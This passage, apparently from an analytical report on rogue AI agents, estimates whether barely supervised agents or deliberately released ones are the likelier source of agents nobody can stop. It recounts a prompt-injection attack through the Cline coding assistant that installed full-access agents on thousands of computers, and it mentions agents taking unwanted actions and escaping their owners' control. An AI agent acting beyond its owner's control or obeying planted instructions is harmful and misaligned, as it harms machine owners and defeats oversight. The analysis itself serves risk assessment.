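The incident is good evidence that agents with no ill intent can do serious damage under a distracted owner. It supports the mechanism behind the claim about barely watched agents, though the owner was a company rather than an individual. It also supports the third view, since few individuals could run tens of thousands of agents on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards.

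### Agents that fit both descriptions

Some people would reject the comparison because a barely supervised agent can end up serving somebody's plan. According to Krebs on Security, attackers used a planted instruction to tamper with Cline, an AI coding assistant. The tampering put a copy of OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The owners didn't know about these agents, which the attackers had installed deliberately.

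The answer can depend on whether hijacked agents are counted as barely watched agents or as deliberate releases. Suppose that outsiders hijack one in 1,000 loosely held agents each year, or 300 of the 300,000, and that one in 100 of the hijacked agents survives. That gives three lasting rogue agents a year.

| Where hijacked agents count | Loosely held | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.03 | 0.5 |
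| With loosely held agents | 3.03 | 0.5 |
| With deliberate releases | 0.03 | 3.5 |

An attacker who hijacks an agent intends the harm, which is a reason to count the agent as a deliberate release. But attackers usually want to keep control, so most hijacked agents aren't releases, and some wouldn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition because the attacker can still stop them. For prevention, it makes more sense to count hijacked agents with the loosely held ones, because the hijackings succeeded only where an owner had left a panel open, installed a bad skill or stopped updating the software.

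Reckless configuration also blurs the line between barely watched agents and deliberate releases. MJ Rathbun's owner didn't intend to release the agent, but the result was close to a release, except that the owner could still switch it off. Someone who made an Automaton agent and kept the server password would still be able to switch it off too. Counting agents by who can still stop them would therefore be more useful than counting them by their makers' intent, and easier to check.

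### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that there are far more barely supervised agents than deliberately released ones, and that each released agent is more likely to escape. They disagree about how large these differences are.

| Point of disagreement | Barely watched agents are the likelier source if | Deliberate releases are the likelier source if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
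| How often loosely held agents leave control | More than about one in 6,000 do each year | Owners or software catch nearly all of them | Five well-known cases, with no usable rate |
| How much planning improves survival | Forgotten agents last nearly as long as released ones | Planned agents last ten or a hundred times as often | Prototypes, and tests on deliberately weak targets |
| How many releases there are | Very few people try | Free software makes it a common hobby | Stars for one project, and no count of running agents |
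| Where hijacked agents count | With the owners who left them open | With the attackers | Thousands of machines in the Cline attack |

On the first point, the two sides often count different events. People who worry about personal agents may count every unwanted email, purchase or blog post, which makes one in 6,000 look far too low. Most owners who have run an agent for a year could probably name something it did that they hadn't wanted. People who trust the off switch count only agents that keep running after the owner has tried to stop them, and there are no confirmed cases of that among personal agents.

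Either way of counting works in the formula, as long as the survival rate changes with it. If one agent in ten does something unwanted each year, 30,000 of the 300,000 leave control in the loosest sense. The number of lasting rogue agents would stay below 0.5 only if fewer than one in 60,000 of those incidents ended with an agent that nobody can stop. Most of the incidents would be trivial, so the survival rate would be very low. Combining the high incident rate from one way of counting with the one in 100 chance of survival from the other would be inconsistent.

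Improvements in freely available models could help both kinds of agent. A better model that runs on a home computer would let a forgotten agent keep working after its owner's account with a provider had lapsed, and would let a released agent avoid providers altogether. But the maker of a released agent can choose such a model on the day of release, while an ordinary owner must already have installed one for some other reason. This probably favours released agents while only a few owners run models at home.
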